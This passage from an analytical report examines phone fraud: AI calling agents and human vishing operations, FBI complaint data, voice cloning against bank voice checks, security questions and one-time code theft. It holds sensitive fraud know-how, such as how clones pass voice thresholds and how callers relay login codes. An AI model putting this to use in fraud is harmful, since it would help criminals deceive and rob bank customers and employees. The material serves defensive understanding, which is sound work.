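Balonx has collected more than 1,100 sets of credentials and financial information since at least October 2025. Group-IB attributes these to the whole service, not to CallFlow specifically, so the fake pages could have collected all of them. CallFlow's control panel has fields for daily calls, success rate and average call length, but Group-IB did not publish their values.

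Group-IB concludes that CallFlow lets one operator run hundreds of fraudulent calls at once. The software defaults to 30 lines. An operator could probably exceed that, because CallFlow can use several phone connections and run several campaigns at the same time, but Group-IB gives no evidence that anyone did.

Even 30 lines could have collected data much faster than Balonx did. If each line spent a tenth of an eight-hour day in conversation, and the conversations averaged 109 seconds, like ViKing's dishonest calls, the 30 lines would hold about 790 conversations a day. If only 5% of those people disclosed a bank login, CallFlow would collect 1,100 logins in four weeks. Balonx as a whole took about ten months to collect that many, counting up to August 2026, when Group-IB published its account. The most likely explanations are that CallFlow was new or little used, worked badly, or stored its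 results somewhere Group-IB did not see.

Group-IB also estimates earnings of 1,728,000 pesos (about $99,000) from 12 steady users. That is exactly the price of 12 individual subscriptions for 48 weeks, or 12 office subscriptions for 24 weeks, so the figure is probably the service's rental income rather than the money its customers stole.

Group-IB writes that most victims could not tell the agent from a human call-centre worker, but it reports no test of this. Like Abnormal, Group-IB sells security products, and it recommends several of them to the banks that Balonx targets.

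### A vishing operation with human callers

Okta, whose software manages employee logins for other companies, obtained inside material on a vishing operation that used human callers. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes the operation's control system, Work Panel, which divides the work among callers, managers and an administrator.

A caller first enters a company's email domain into a target-research tool, which lists the company's employees with their job titles, email addresses and direct phone numbers. The details come from a commercial business directory, so this part of the research requires neither hacking nor a language model. The caller then picks an employee likely to believe a call from the IT help desk and phones them.

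While the caller talks, a manager watches the targeted employee's progress through a fake login page and chooses which page appears next. The password and one-time codes go to the manager, not the caller, so callers have no stolen logins to sell to a competitor. Crews can therefore hire callers after a short test, pay them for each successful capture and replace them easily. The administrator can also secretly watch a caller's screen.

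Diallo thinks whoever built Work Panel probably had substantial help from AI coding tools. If so, AI made the software cheaper to build but did not replace the callers.

| | ATHR | CallFlow | Work Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks to the victim | AI agent or human | AI agent | Human |
| Main targets | Users of eight technology and cryptocurrency brands | Mexican bank customers | Company employees |
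| Evidence of use | A dashboard with 243 interactions | Prepared campaigns and a phone list | Use by at least one known criminal group |

Diallo gives no count of calls or victims either, but other sources have more evidence about the group that used Work Panel. Okta links the console to a group also known as CORDIAL SPIDER, which GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* treats as the group Google tracks as UNC6671. Google's account, *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026), describes an extensive campaign in which the group used phone calls to get into companies' cloud systems.

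Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a law firm article that draws on Google's research, reports that the group targeted dozens of prominent US financial institutions in the summer of 2026 and demanded between $750,000 and $3 million from each victim. *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 firms and that some paid. Neither source shows that the group used Work Panel for every call.

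The campaign also shows how a human caller can gather personal data at scale without making many calls. A caller who deceives the right employee may get every customer's details, while an AI agent that phones bank customers gets them one person at a time. One asset manager confirmed that attackers used social engineering to reach its cloud systems in July and stole names, birth dates, contact details and Social Security numbers.

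Phone scams with human callers also operate at large scale. SC Media's *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reports that police seized 1,794 workstations from operations whose staff posed as bank officials, brokers and police. SC Media's *5 charged in UK investigation into Russian Coms scam platform* (2026) describes a service that disguised callers' phone numbers and carried more than 1.8 million scam calls to about 170,000 victims. Nobody has documented a call volume close to that for ATHR or CallFlow.

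### Why skilled groups still use people

One reason is that wages hardly matter when a successful call is worth so much. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women*, reports that an alliance of extortion groups offered women $500 to $1,000 upfront for each call to a company's IT help desk. By comparison, ViKing's dishonest calls cost $0.39 each.

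If one successful call in ten leads to a $750,000 ransom, a successful call is worth $75,000 on average. A caller who charges $1,000 per call then covers her fee if she raises the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points. In a fraud that earns $136 per victim, the figure Heiding and colleagues assumed, the same fee would exceed the earnings even if every call succeeded.

Miller-Osborn suggests that the groups want women because help-desk staff may have learned to expect a different kind of attacker. But speech synthesis can produce a woman's voice for a few cents, and the groups give their recruits scripts, so they probably hire people because they think a person will cope better when an employee becomes suspicious or asks something unexpected. The advertisement shows what the groups said they were willing to pay, but it does not prove that anyone received the money.

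A failed call to one of these targets may also set the attacker back further. A bank customer who hangs up on CallFlow costs its operator a few cents, and the operator has thousands more to call. A help desk that recognises a fraudulent call can warn the whole company, and a large company has only a few help desks.

Work Panel's operators pay human callers by results, so failed calls cost them nothing in wages, whereas an AI agent's failed calls still use speech services that must be paid for. Operators who rely on human callers also don't have to worry that an AI company will close their account.

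Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) gives further evidence of demand for human callers. It describes phishing kits designed to help a caller keep a fake login page in step with the conversation, and quotes Diallo as saying that criminals now sell calling expertise as a service. Hackread's *ShinyHunters Target 100+ Firms Using Phone Calls to Bypass SSO Security* reports that the security company Silent Push found human-led calling in a campaign against more than 100 organisations. Okta recommends login methods that cannot be phished, which would protect employees from both human and AI callers.

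Büyükkaya (2025), however, reports in *ShinyHunters Calling* that affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used two commercial AI calling platforms to automate their calls and adapt to victims' answers. If so, skilled criminals had already adopted conversational agents by September 2025.

However, Büyükkaya does not say how many calls the agents made or which thefts they contributed to, and the screenshots of one platform show its ordinary features. Büyükkaya also quotes the group's leader as saying that members of Scattered Spider, an allied group, made all the voice phishing calls, and describes the leader recruiting people who had already proved their skill on the phone. A criminal's statement is weak evidence by itself, but the recruitment supports it. Perhaps the group used AI for simpler calls and people for the important ones.

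Investigators may also be missing some AI callers. An investigator who has only a stolen login and a fake page can't tell whether a person or a machine made the call. Most of these reports also predate September 2026, when OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. Faster and more natural agents could reduce the advantage of human callers, especially for groups that can't recruit good ones.

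### What the FBI's complaint figures include

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which gives a wider view than studies of individual kits. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), it was the first edition to report losses to AI-related scams. In 2025, the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of more than $893 million (4.3% of all reported losses).

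The definition of "AI related" is very broad and covers any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. Nobody has to establish that the criminals used AI, or what they used it for. A complaint about a fake investment in an AI company could qualify, and so could one about a call from a human whose voice sounded artificial to the victim. Mistakes about voices may be common, since listeners in the survey by Heiding and colleagues mistook most of the human voices for AI.

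The count also leaves out people who never realised that AI was involved. The FBI argues that there are many of them, because investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion. That comparison doesn't establish the point, since the gap would be just as wide if most investment scammers used no AI.

| Type of complaint | Mentioned AI | All complaints | Losses where AI was mentioned |
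|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 72,984 | $632.0 million |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | 47,794 | $19.5 million |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 67,456 | $18.8 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 191,561 | $10.3 million |
| Identity theft | 460 | 31,675 | $1.6 million |

None of these categories isolates AI phone agents. The phishing and spoofing category covers emails, texts and phone calls, and only 0.4% of its complaints mentioned AI. The FBI separately reports losses of over $5 million from distress scams, in which criminals may clone a relative's voice. But these scams don't require a conversational agent, because a person can speak through a voice clone or play a recording of one.

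The breakdown by type is also incomplete. Each complaint is supposed to have exactly one type, but the FBI's full list of AI-related complaints by type adds up to only 13,496. Another 8,868 complaints, with about $95 million in losses, have no type listed, and the FBI does not explain why.

The count probably also misses most data harvesting, because people who haven't yet lost money have little reason to complain. If a criminal uses their data years later, they may report identity theft without connecting it to the call.

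The figures cannot show whether AI fraud is growing, because the FBI did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024. Next year's report will allow a first comparison, but an increase could come from more criminals using AI or from more victims suspecting it.

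## Voice samples and bank voice checks

ATHR records every call, so even a victim who discloses nothing may leave a sample of their voice. A criminal could use it to make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. The clone might fool the victim's relatives, a company that accepts spoken consent, or a bank that uses voice authentication, which checks identity by comparing a caller's voice with a stored profile.

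### How much speech a clone needs

Public warnings often say that three seconds of speech is enough to clone a voice. Starling Bank made that claim in a campaign covered by FF News' *AI Voice Cloning Scams Could Catch Millions Out*, and *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats an older finding that three seconds can give an "85 % voice match". A match percentage does not show how often such a clone would deceive a listener or a bank.

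Newer studies measure more carefully how similar two voices are. A program converts each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, then calculates how closely two lists point in the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them). A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated voices score much lower.

In a test on 30 speakers in *RSE-TTS* (2026), the average similarity between clone and speaker rose from 0.38 with 3 seconds of speech to 0.52 with 12 seconds and 0.57 with 24. The 3-second score is probably too high, because the system also used a separate summary of the voice that always came from the 24-second recording.

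Other systems level off sooner. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open-source cloning systems and found that likeness improved fastest up to about 8 to 12 seconds of audio, although the stronger systems kept improving after that. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), similarity ratings rose only from 3.87 with two seconds to 4.03 with eight. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports a plateau at four seconds and a sharp drop below two. The papers use different systems and measures, so their scores are not comparable, but together they suggest three seconds gives a rough likeness and ten a better one.

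A phone agent can easily collect that much speech. ViKing's dishonest calls lasted 109 seconds on average. A person who spoke for a third of that time would provide 36 seconds of speech, compared with a second or less from someone who only said "hello?"

The sound quality of the sample matters too. An ordinary phone line removes the highest and lowest frequencies, and people often answer in a car or a noisy kitchen. In *Alania-2* (2026), background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speaker made the cloning system skip 29% to 49% of the words it was meant to say. About half of the systems that Jin and colleagues tested didn't make many more word errors when the sample had background noise, but all of them sounded less like the speaker when somebody else was talking in the sample.

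Developers are working on cloning voices from poor-quality audio. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports similarity scores of 76% for clones made from noisy recordings and 74% for echoing ones. Its tests also include a set of mostly telephone-like recordings, so the developers evidently expect people to clone voices from such audio. Phone-quality audio probably makes a clone worse without preventing cloning.

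A cloned voice also has to reach the bank over a phone line. When Jin and colleagues passed finished clones through a simulated phone line, it distorted the sound more noticeably than ordinary audio compression did. A bank can't simply treat that distortion as a warning sign, because phone lines distort real customers' voices too.

### How a voice check decides

A customer who signs up for voice authentication records some speech, often a set phrase, and the bank's system stores a numerical profile of the voice. On later calls, the system compares the caller's voice with the profile and calculates a similarity score. It accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen.

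A bank's voice check can accept the wrong person (a false acceptance) or reject the real customer (a false rejection). Raising the threshold for a match reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections.

Suppose the threshold is 0.55. A customer who scores 0.72 and a clone that scores 0.60 both get in, while a stranger who scores 0.25 does not. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would stop the clone, but would also lock out the customer when a cold lowers her score to 0.62. The next table extends this example to 1,000 calls of each kind, again with invented numbers.

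| Threshold | Customers rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 6 | 970 |
| 0.55 | 16 | 0 | 734 |
| 0.65 | 238 | 0 | 266 |

Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 keeps out the last few strangers while rejecting few additional customers. A threshold high enough to keep out most of the clones also rejects almost a quarter of the customers, because a good clone scores nearly as high as the person it imitates. A bank that has tested its system only on strangers may therefore not know how it performs against clones.

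In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested voice authentication systems with cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the threshold so that only one stranger in 10,000 would pass.

| Cloning tool | Average similarity | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
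| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |

These figures suggest a threshold of around 0.58, since slightly more than half of the clones passed when the average was 0.598 and slightly fewer than half when it was 0.558. Real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so raising the threshold much would have rejected customers.

The experiment does not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that clones trained on "very small samples" can easily get past commercial systems. The researchers used 20 minutes of speech from each person, far more than a short phone call would provide, and they built the voice check themselves from a published design and public recordings. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) adds that the work included little testing of distortion from real-world channels. The experiment is good evidence that a strict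 threshold alone does not stop clones, but it does not show how often a sample from a phone call would get somebody into a bank account.

Banks can add a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues tested one that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from tools it had trained on. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate when it is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real voices. On speech from eight unfamiliar systems, the rate rose to 24.84%, so a bank using that setting would miss about a quarter of the clones and flag about a quarter of its real customers.

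Results also depend heavily on the cloning system. Across the nine detectors Jin and colleagues tested, the median error rate was below 1% for one system's clones and 41% for another's, where guessing would give 50%. Noise is easier to deal with. It raised the error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training recordings brought the rate down to 2.55%.

### Journalists' tests on their own accounts

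In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a voice clone made from five minutes of speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The BBC reporter Shari Vahl did the same at two other British banks, Santander and Halifax, with a clone made from a radio interview (*Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*). Devlin covered the BBC test in November 2024 in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*.

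Three successes at three banks show that clones can pass voice checks, but they don't show how often. Even if the three were a fair sample, they would fit a true success rate as low as 29%, and journalists are less likely to publish a failed attempt. Vahl also called from her registered phone number, which Santander's system recognised before the voice check. She points out that a criminal would have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. She did not test whether a call that only displayed her number would have worked.

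Passing the voice check did not necessarily let Vahl move money. She argues that the account information available at that stage is still useful to criminals, and describes a woman who trusted a fraudulent caller because he knew about her recent transactions. Criminals could therefore use a voice clone to collect more personal data as well as to steal.

Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud from voice ID. That is somewhat reassuring, but a bank may not recognise such fraud, because its records would show that the customer passed the check. Both banks said voice ID was safer than knowledge-based authentication, which relies on security answers. They may be right even though cloned voices can pass the check, since a caller can sometimes get a security answer by asking for it.

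Neither bank announced a change in its reply to Vahl, and it is unclear whether banks or regulators have tightened these checks since. Both banks described voice ID as one of several layers of security, which is close to what Hong and colleagues recommend. Removing it would also disadvantage some customers. BISI's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* notes that voice checks help people who struggle with passwords or have complex accessibility needs.

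### Can people recognise a clone?

People find it hard to tell a voice clone from the person it imitates. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial ElevenLabs tool, using two short recordings of each. They then asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person.

| Pair of clips | Median share judged the same person |
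|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and that speaker's clone | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

The last row shows that listeners were not calling every pair the same. Like somebody who picks up the phone, they had not been told that some of the voices might be synthetic. Another 300 listeners, who had been told, correctly identified 61% of clones and 67% of real voices, which is better than guessing but not good enough to rely on.

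In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones made from about four minutes of speech could sound as real as human recordings. The researchers removed breaths and hesitations from both sets of recordings, which may have made the human voices less recognisably human. The listeners in these studies were also judging strangers' voices. A mother who knows her son's voice well might notice something in a clone that they would miss, though she might also be too frightened to listen for it.

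The vishing study *Can You Tell It's AI?* used ready-made AI voices rather than clones. Its 22 participants classified 16 short clips and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, but the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong. People who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 37.5% on average. The paper's separate measure of how well participants told the voices apart was close to zero, so the safer conclusion is that they were guessing.

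*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, that people distinguished real voices from AI ones significantly better than chance. Differences between voice systems and recordings could easily explain why the results vary.

The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. Nine of the 22 participants in the vishing study had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme, but they misclassified an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Müller and Choong, however, found that players of their listening game improved over successive rounds. A person who answers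 an unexpected call has no chance to practise first, so calling back on a known number is a better defence than listening closely.

### Do criminals collect voices by phone?

According to several warnings, criminals call people just to record their voices. In one version, the caller stays silent so that the person keeps saying "hello?". In another, the caller asks "can you hear me?" to record a "yes", which a criminal could pass off as consent to a purchase without cloning the voice. Group-IB warns that a greeting as short as "Hello? Who is this?" may give a scammer enough audio for a clone, but gives no example of a criminal doing this.

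The cloning studies cast doubt on the warning about greetings. A greeting lasts a second or two, and in at least one system a clone made from so short a sample sounds much less like the speaker. Silent calls also have more ordinary explanations. Automatic dialling systems sometimes place more calls than staff can take, and some callers only want to check whether a number is in use.

Olliers' *Voice Recognition Fraud Offences*, a page from a law firm, warns that callers may trick people into saying phrases such as "My voice is my password". A recording of the exact phrase could help a criminal but isn't essential, because a clone can say words the person never spoke. Vahl's clone was made from a radio interview, yet it gave the banks their set phrase.

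The claim about longer calls is better documented. In February 2026 National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, described an operation that begins with a "lifestyle survey" by phone, in which the caller collects personal, health and financial details (National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims' voices cloned*). Criminals then clone the victim's voice to fake consent to direct debits, which let a company take regular payments from a bank account. According to The Independent's *Urgent warning over AI phone scam targeting older victims*, the criminals present the cloned recordings as "proof" of permission.

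Using a recording of a cloned voice to convince a business that a customer agreed to pay is different from the bank tests. The recording may never go through a voice authentication system, and the business may have no earlier recording of the customer to compare it with.

National Trading Standards does not say how many victims there were, whether people or AI agents conducted the surveys, or how it established that the recordings were clones. Criminals could have edited genuine speech from the survey calls instead. Its figure of nearly 21 million blocked calls covers scam calls in general, so it does not measure voice cloning.

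The announcement also does not state outright that the clones were made from the survey recordings, only that criminals used the "data" from the calls. Credit Strategy's *AI voice cloning scam fraud rises with new phone fraud tactics* cites a consumer group that interprets the surveys as a way to collect speech as well as answers. That is plausible, since a survey keeps people talking, but the published evidence neither confirms it nor rules it out.

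For many targets, a criminal could get a voice sample without calling. Group-IB lists social media, webinars, virtual meetings and voicemail among the places where criminals find samples.

| Source | Amount of speech | Sound quality | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a phone agent | Often 30 seconds or more | Phone quality | Answers to the agent's questions |
| Public video or interview | Often several minutes | Usually better | Whatever the person has made public |
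| Voicemail greeting | A few seconds | Phone quality | Sometimes a name |

Public recordings are the better source of voice samples for executives, journalists and anyone who often posts videos. A call is more useful against people who have never put their voice online, including many of the older people the direct debit operation appears to target. A call also links the voice to a phone number, a bank and a date of birth. An AI agent that is already calling thousands of people for their personal data would collect the recordings at almost no extra cost, whether or not its operator had planned to clone anyone.

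### Consent checks and other protections

Companies that sell voice cloning can ask for proof of the speaker's consent. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported an independent test of such checks and concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), they required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that Consumer Reports easily got around this. Descript required a recorded statement of consent. NBC Miami calls this somewhat effective, but IT Brew reports that it was also easy to bypass.

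The test is more than a year old, and the companies may have changed their checks since. Weak checks at a popular company like ElevenLabs still matter. Its tools produced the clones in Cox's bank test and in the studies by Barrington and Lavan. Barrington and colleagues also note that a magician used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month, to make a fake recording of President Biden that went out to an estimated tens of thousands of voters in January 2024.

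Consumer Reports wants companies to add a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. A company could, for example, ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and compare that voice with the sample. This would stop a casual user who has only an old video, but it could fail against a voice cloned with another company's tool, for the same reasons that bank checks fail. It also wouldn't affect open-source systems like those in *RVCBench*, which criminals can run themselves.

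People can also protect recordings before publishing them, with tools that add faint noise that disrupts cloning but that listeners barely notice. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these tools made most systems' clones noticeably worse, and that ordinary noise-removal software did not fully undo the effect. The added noise could protect an interview or a video, but not a live phone conversation, because the caller records the voice before anyone can alter it.

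## Security answers and one-time codes

Many companies identify callers by asking for personal facts, such as a previous address, instead of by recognizing their voices. This is called knowledge-based authentication. A one-time code is meant to show that the caller has the customer's phone at that moment. An AI agent can ask for both in one conversation, but a stolen code is useful for only minutes, while a personal fact stays useful for years.

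### The Get Transcript case

The best-documented case of stolen personal data being used to get into accounts predates AI phone agents. In January 2014 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, launched Get Transcript, a website where taxpayers could download their tax records. Users had to give a working email address and five personal details. The IRS (2015) listed Social Security information, date of birth, filing status and street address among them. Users then answered several questions that supposedly only the taxpayer could answer.

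In May 2015 IRS security staff noticed many undeliverable confirmation emails and traced them to suspicious internet domains. The agency took the service offline a week later. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, described what happened to 224,688 attempts from these domains in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals Potentially Affected...* (2016).

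| Step | Attempts | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five personal details | 224,688 | 151,943 | 68% |
| Identity questions | 151,943 | 124,870 | 82% |

The questions stopped fewer than one in five of the impostors who reached them. The first step stopped nearly a third, probably because many of the stolen records were wrong or incomplete, although system errors caused some of the failures. A phone call could fill such gaps in the records.

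The IRS said only that the data came from outside the agency. FCW's *IG: 700,000 taxpayer accounts could be compromised* (2016) reports that criminals could find many of the answers with ordinary online search tools. The case therefore shows that personal details, whatever their source, give access to accounts when knowing them counts as proof of identity, but it does not show that anyone collected the data by conversation.

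The impostors obtained 113,383 transcripts in this first group of attempts. A transcript can contain the Social Security numbers of children, a former spouse or a day care provider, so each one could expose several people. A transcript also helps a thief file a false tax return that resembles the victim's real one. The IRS blocked $119 million in refunds on 34,201 returns that it flagged as likely identity theft. It paid $62 million on another 22,318 that it had not flagged, though some of those probably came from the real taxpayers.

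The official count grew twice as investigators widened their search, according to the IRS (2016).

| Announced | Accounts possibly accessed | Targeted without success |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 114,000 | 111,000 |
| August 2015 | 220,000 | 170,000 |
| February 2016 | 390,000 | 295,000 |
| Total | 724,000 | 576,000 |

The last group is the least certain because TIGTA found most of it by looking for email addresses used for ten or more accounts, and the IRS pointed out that a family member or tax preparer might have a legitimate reason to do that. But 28 of the addresses were each used to try more than 1,000 accounts.

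The IRS wrote to the people affected. Those whose records the impostors had accessed were offered free credit monitoring and could request a six-digit number to confirm their identity with the IRS. The agency can replace that number, unlike a date of birth. It also limited each email address to one account and planned a stronger login. The agency had rated the risk as low, although TIGTA (2015) found that government standards already required more than one kind of proof for such a service.

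### Why security answers are weak

Get Transcript chose the questions itself, but many websites have let users pick a question and store an answer. *New Research: Some Tough Questions for 'Security Questions'* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015) summarises a study of hundreds of millions of such answers at Google. An attacker with one guess had a 19.7% chance of naming an English speaker's favourite food, because so many had answered "pizza". With ten guesses, an attacker had a 39% chance of naming a Korean speaker's city of birth. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

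An attacker may be able to look up the answers to security questions. The slides for the study, Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues' *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, list birth registries, school yearbooks and social media profiles as sources. They also describe how somebody got into the politician Sarah Palin's Yahoo account in 2008 by answering questions about her date of birth and where she met her husband.

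Customers often could not recall the less obvious answers. Only 9% of users could recall their frequent flyer number when they needed it. Overall, 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answers. The Get Transcript impostors failed only 18% of the time, though they faced a different kind of question.

About 37% of people had given false answers to security questions to make them harder to guess. This made the answers easier to guess, because many people chose the same false ones. Lying was a better defence in Zhan and Such's chatbot trial, where the aim was to collect true facts. A random false answer, saved in a password manager, would protect a customer from someone who tries to guess it or look it up in public records, but not from a caller who persuades her to read it out.

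Adding a second question makes guessing much harder. Bursztein and Caron calculated the effect for city of birth and father's middle name, using ten guesses:

| Question | Attacker guesses it | Customer recalls it |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 6.9% | 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% | 74% |
| Both | 1% | 59% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it, which assumes that success on one question is independent of success on the other. That may be reasonable for guessing, but it fails for a conversation, because someone who has told a friendly caller her city of birth is probably more likely than most to tell the same caller her father's middle name.

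Customers also cannot change the facts used in security answers after a leak, as they can quickly change a password. A mother's maiden name remains the right answer at every company that asks for it.

### The current standard and the call centre

In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency NIST now states that knowledge-based authentication (asking personal questions) "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification", the step that links an applicant to a claimed identity. Acceptable methods include sending a code to a confirmed address, comparing the applicant's face with an identity document, and having the applicant sign in to an existing account. An organisation may still use personal questions as an additional fraud check.

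The ban has a limited reach. NIST writes these guidelines for federal agencies' online services, and a private bank's call centre can ignore them.

Figures on how many call centres still rely on personal questions come mainly from companies that sell alternatives. TRUSTID, which sold caller authentication, reported in 2018 that 92% of the contact centres in its survey identified callers by asking for personal information. PCI Pal, which also sells to contact centres, cites research that a live agent handled 88% of identity checks in the United States and 92% in Britain in 2025. The newer figures measure only who does the checking, so they don't establish that the share of centres asking for personal information is still 92%. They do suggest that few call centres have moved to voice authentication, which accounted for about 1% of checks.

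The tax agency's own phone lines provide better evidence of the danger. In *Actions Were Not Taken to Timely Strengthen Practitioner Priority Service Telephone Line Authentication Controls* (2024), TIGTA describes impostors who called a line reserved for tax professionals. A caller who passed the checks could request records for up to five taxpayers at once. Between August 2023 and April 2024, criminals filed 4,828 false returns connected with the scheme, claiming nearly $462 million. The IRS stopped most of them but lost more than $47 million on the other 574. Colleagues had warned managers about such fraud as early as August 2021, but the agency did not give staff a way to confirm, during the call, that the online mailbox receiving the records belonged to the real tax professional until April 2024.

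A second scheme targeted employers' tax refunds. TIGTA's *Authenticating Callers' Identity on Business and Practitioner Telephone Lines Needs to Be Strengthened...* (2025) found that IRS staff had released tax information without properly checking who was calling. IRS rules also allowed staff to change a business's address if the caller confirmed the old one, which is rarely secret. Investigators identified more than $93 million in fraudulent refund cheques and stopped payment on most, but the government lost at least $2.7 million. Staff had recorded the impostors' first requests in the account notes, but colleagues who took later calls did not always read those notes.

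TIGTA redacted much of its description of what the callers did in both schemes. Neither report attributes the calls to AI, so people may have made all of them.

### Automated calls that test stolen data

Criminals use machines to call companies, often to check whether stolen data is still valid. At the Black Hat security conference, a speaker from the security company Pindrop described fraudsters who keyed one stolen Social Security number after another into a bank's phone menu until it accepted one, according to Threatpost. This does not require a language model.

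The most detailed recent case also comes from Pindrop, which sells software for detecting such calls. *How Real-Time Bot Detection Shut Down 94.3% of IVR Attacks* (2026) describes automated calls to the phone menu of a large American health organisation. The callers checked which accounts existed, collected personal and health information, and tried different menu options to see which disclosed the most. Many of the accounts held savings for medical costs. Pindrop counted more than 30,000 such calls in a year. They peaked at 6,668 in January 2026 and fell to 383 in April, after the organisation had begun detecting them and restricting what suspicious callers could do.

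*Five Hidden Costs of Bots in Your Healthcare Contact Center* (Barr, 2026) cites the same case and attributes it in a footnote to a single anonymous customer. Pindrop's software decided which calls were automated, and the company gives no error rate. The organisation receives more than 10 million calls a year, so wrongly flagging 0.3% of them would produce about 30,000 false alarms. False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the count, however, because it fell sharply, and a steady error rate would have produced similar numbers in January and April. Some of the flagged calls may still have been harmless, since Barr notes that doctors' offices and pharmacies also use automated callers.

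Pindrop believes the fall happened because attackers moved to easier targets, but they may also have learned to avoid detection. The "$73 million protected" is the combined balance of the targeted accounts, not money that anyone tried to withdraw. Pindrop does not report how many accounts criminals took over, or whether the callers could hold a conversation.

Other companies describe the same pattern. TransUnion, which sells call authentication, warns of bots that test account numbers and balances on phone menus. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, describes fraudsters probing these menus to get or confirm data, but its analysis draws on another vendor's platform. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* reports a Pindrop growth estimate, which is hard to interpret without the starting number of calls.

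Krebs on Security, a site run by an independent journalist, reports a rare example from outside the industry, based on a customer's account. Scammers who phoned a woman knew her last three card transactions, which made her trust them. Her husband found that the card company's automated line read out recent transactions to anyone who appeared to be calling from her number.

Criminals can also use phone menus to correct their data. If a menu rejects one date of birth and accepts another, the caller learns which is right. NIST calls this "data washing" and requires identity services to prevent failed applicants from working out which details were right. A call centre can do the same by asking for all the details before responding and, if any are wrong, refusing the caller without saying which.

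### Why a one-time code needs a live conversation

One-time codes expire too quickly to stockpile. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a code sent to a person's phone must expire within 10 minutes and work only once.

The site sends a code only when somebody tries to log in, so the criminal must first get the password from an old leak or a fake login page, then enter it on the real site while the victim is on the phone. The victim reads the code out or types it into the fake page, and the criminal uses it before it expires. The phishing kits that Okta examined coordinate these steps.

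Because of this timing, the number of codes thieves could steal used to depend on how many people were available to talk to victims. AI agents loosen that limit, but each conversation still needs its own login attempt at the right moment. Software would have to automate those attempts too before code theft could grow as easily as the collection of birthdays.

Barr writes that fraudsters get past personal questions in more than half of attempts and past one-time codes in about a quarter, but gives no source for either number. It is plausible that personal questions fail more often, because a criminal can prepare the answers in advance but has to obtain the code during the attack.

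Replacing the code with a button does not solve the problem. Some services send a request to the customer's phone to approve a login, and a caller can tell the customer to expect it. Others show a number on the login screen that the customer must match on the phone, but Okta points out that a caller can read that number to the customer.

### Passkeys and hardware keys

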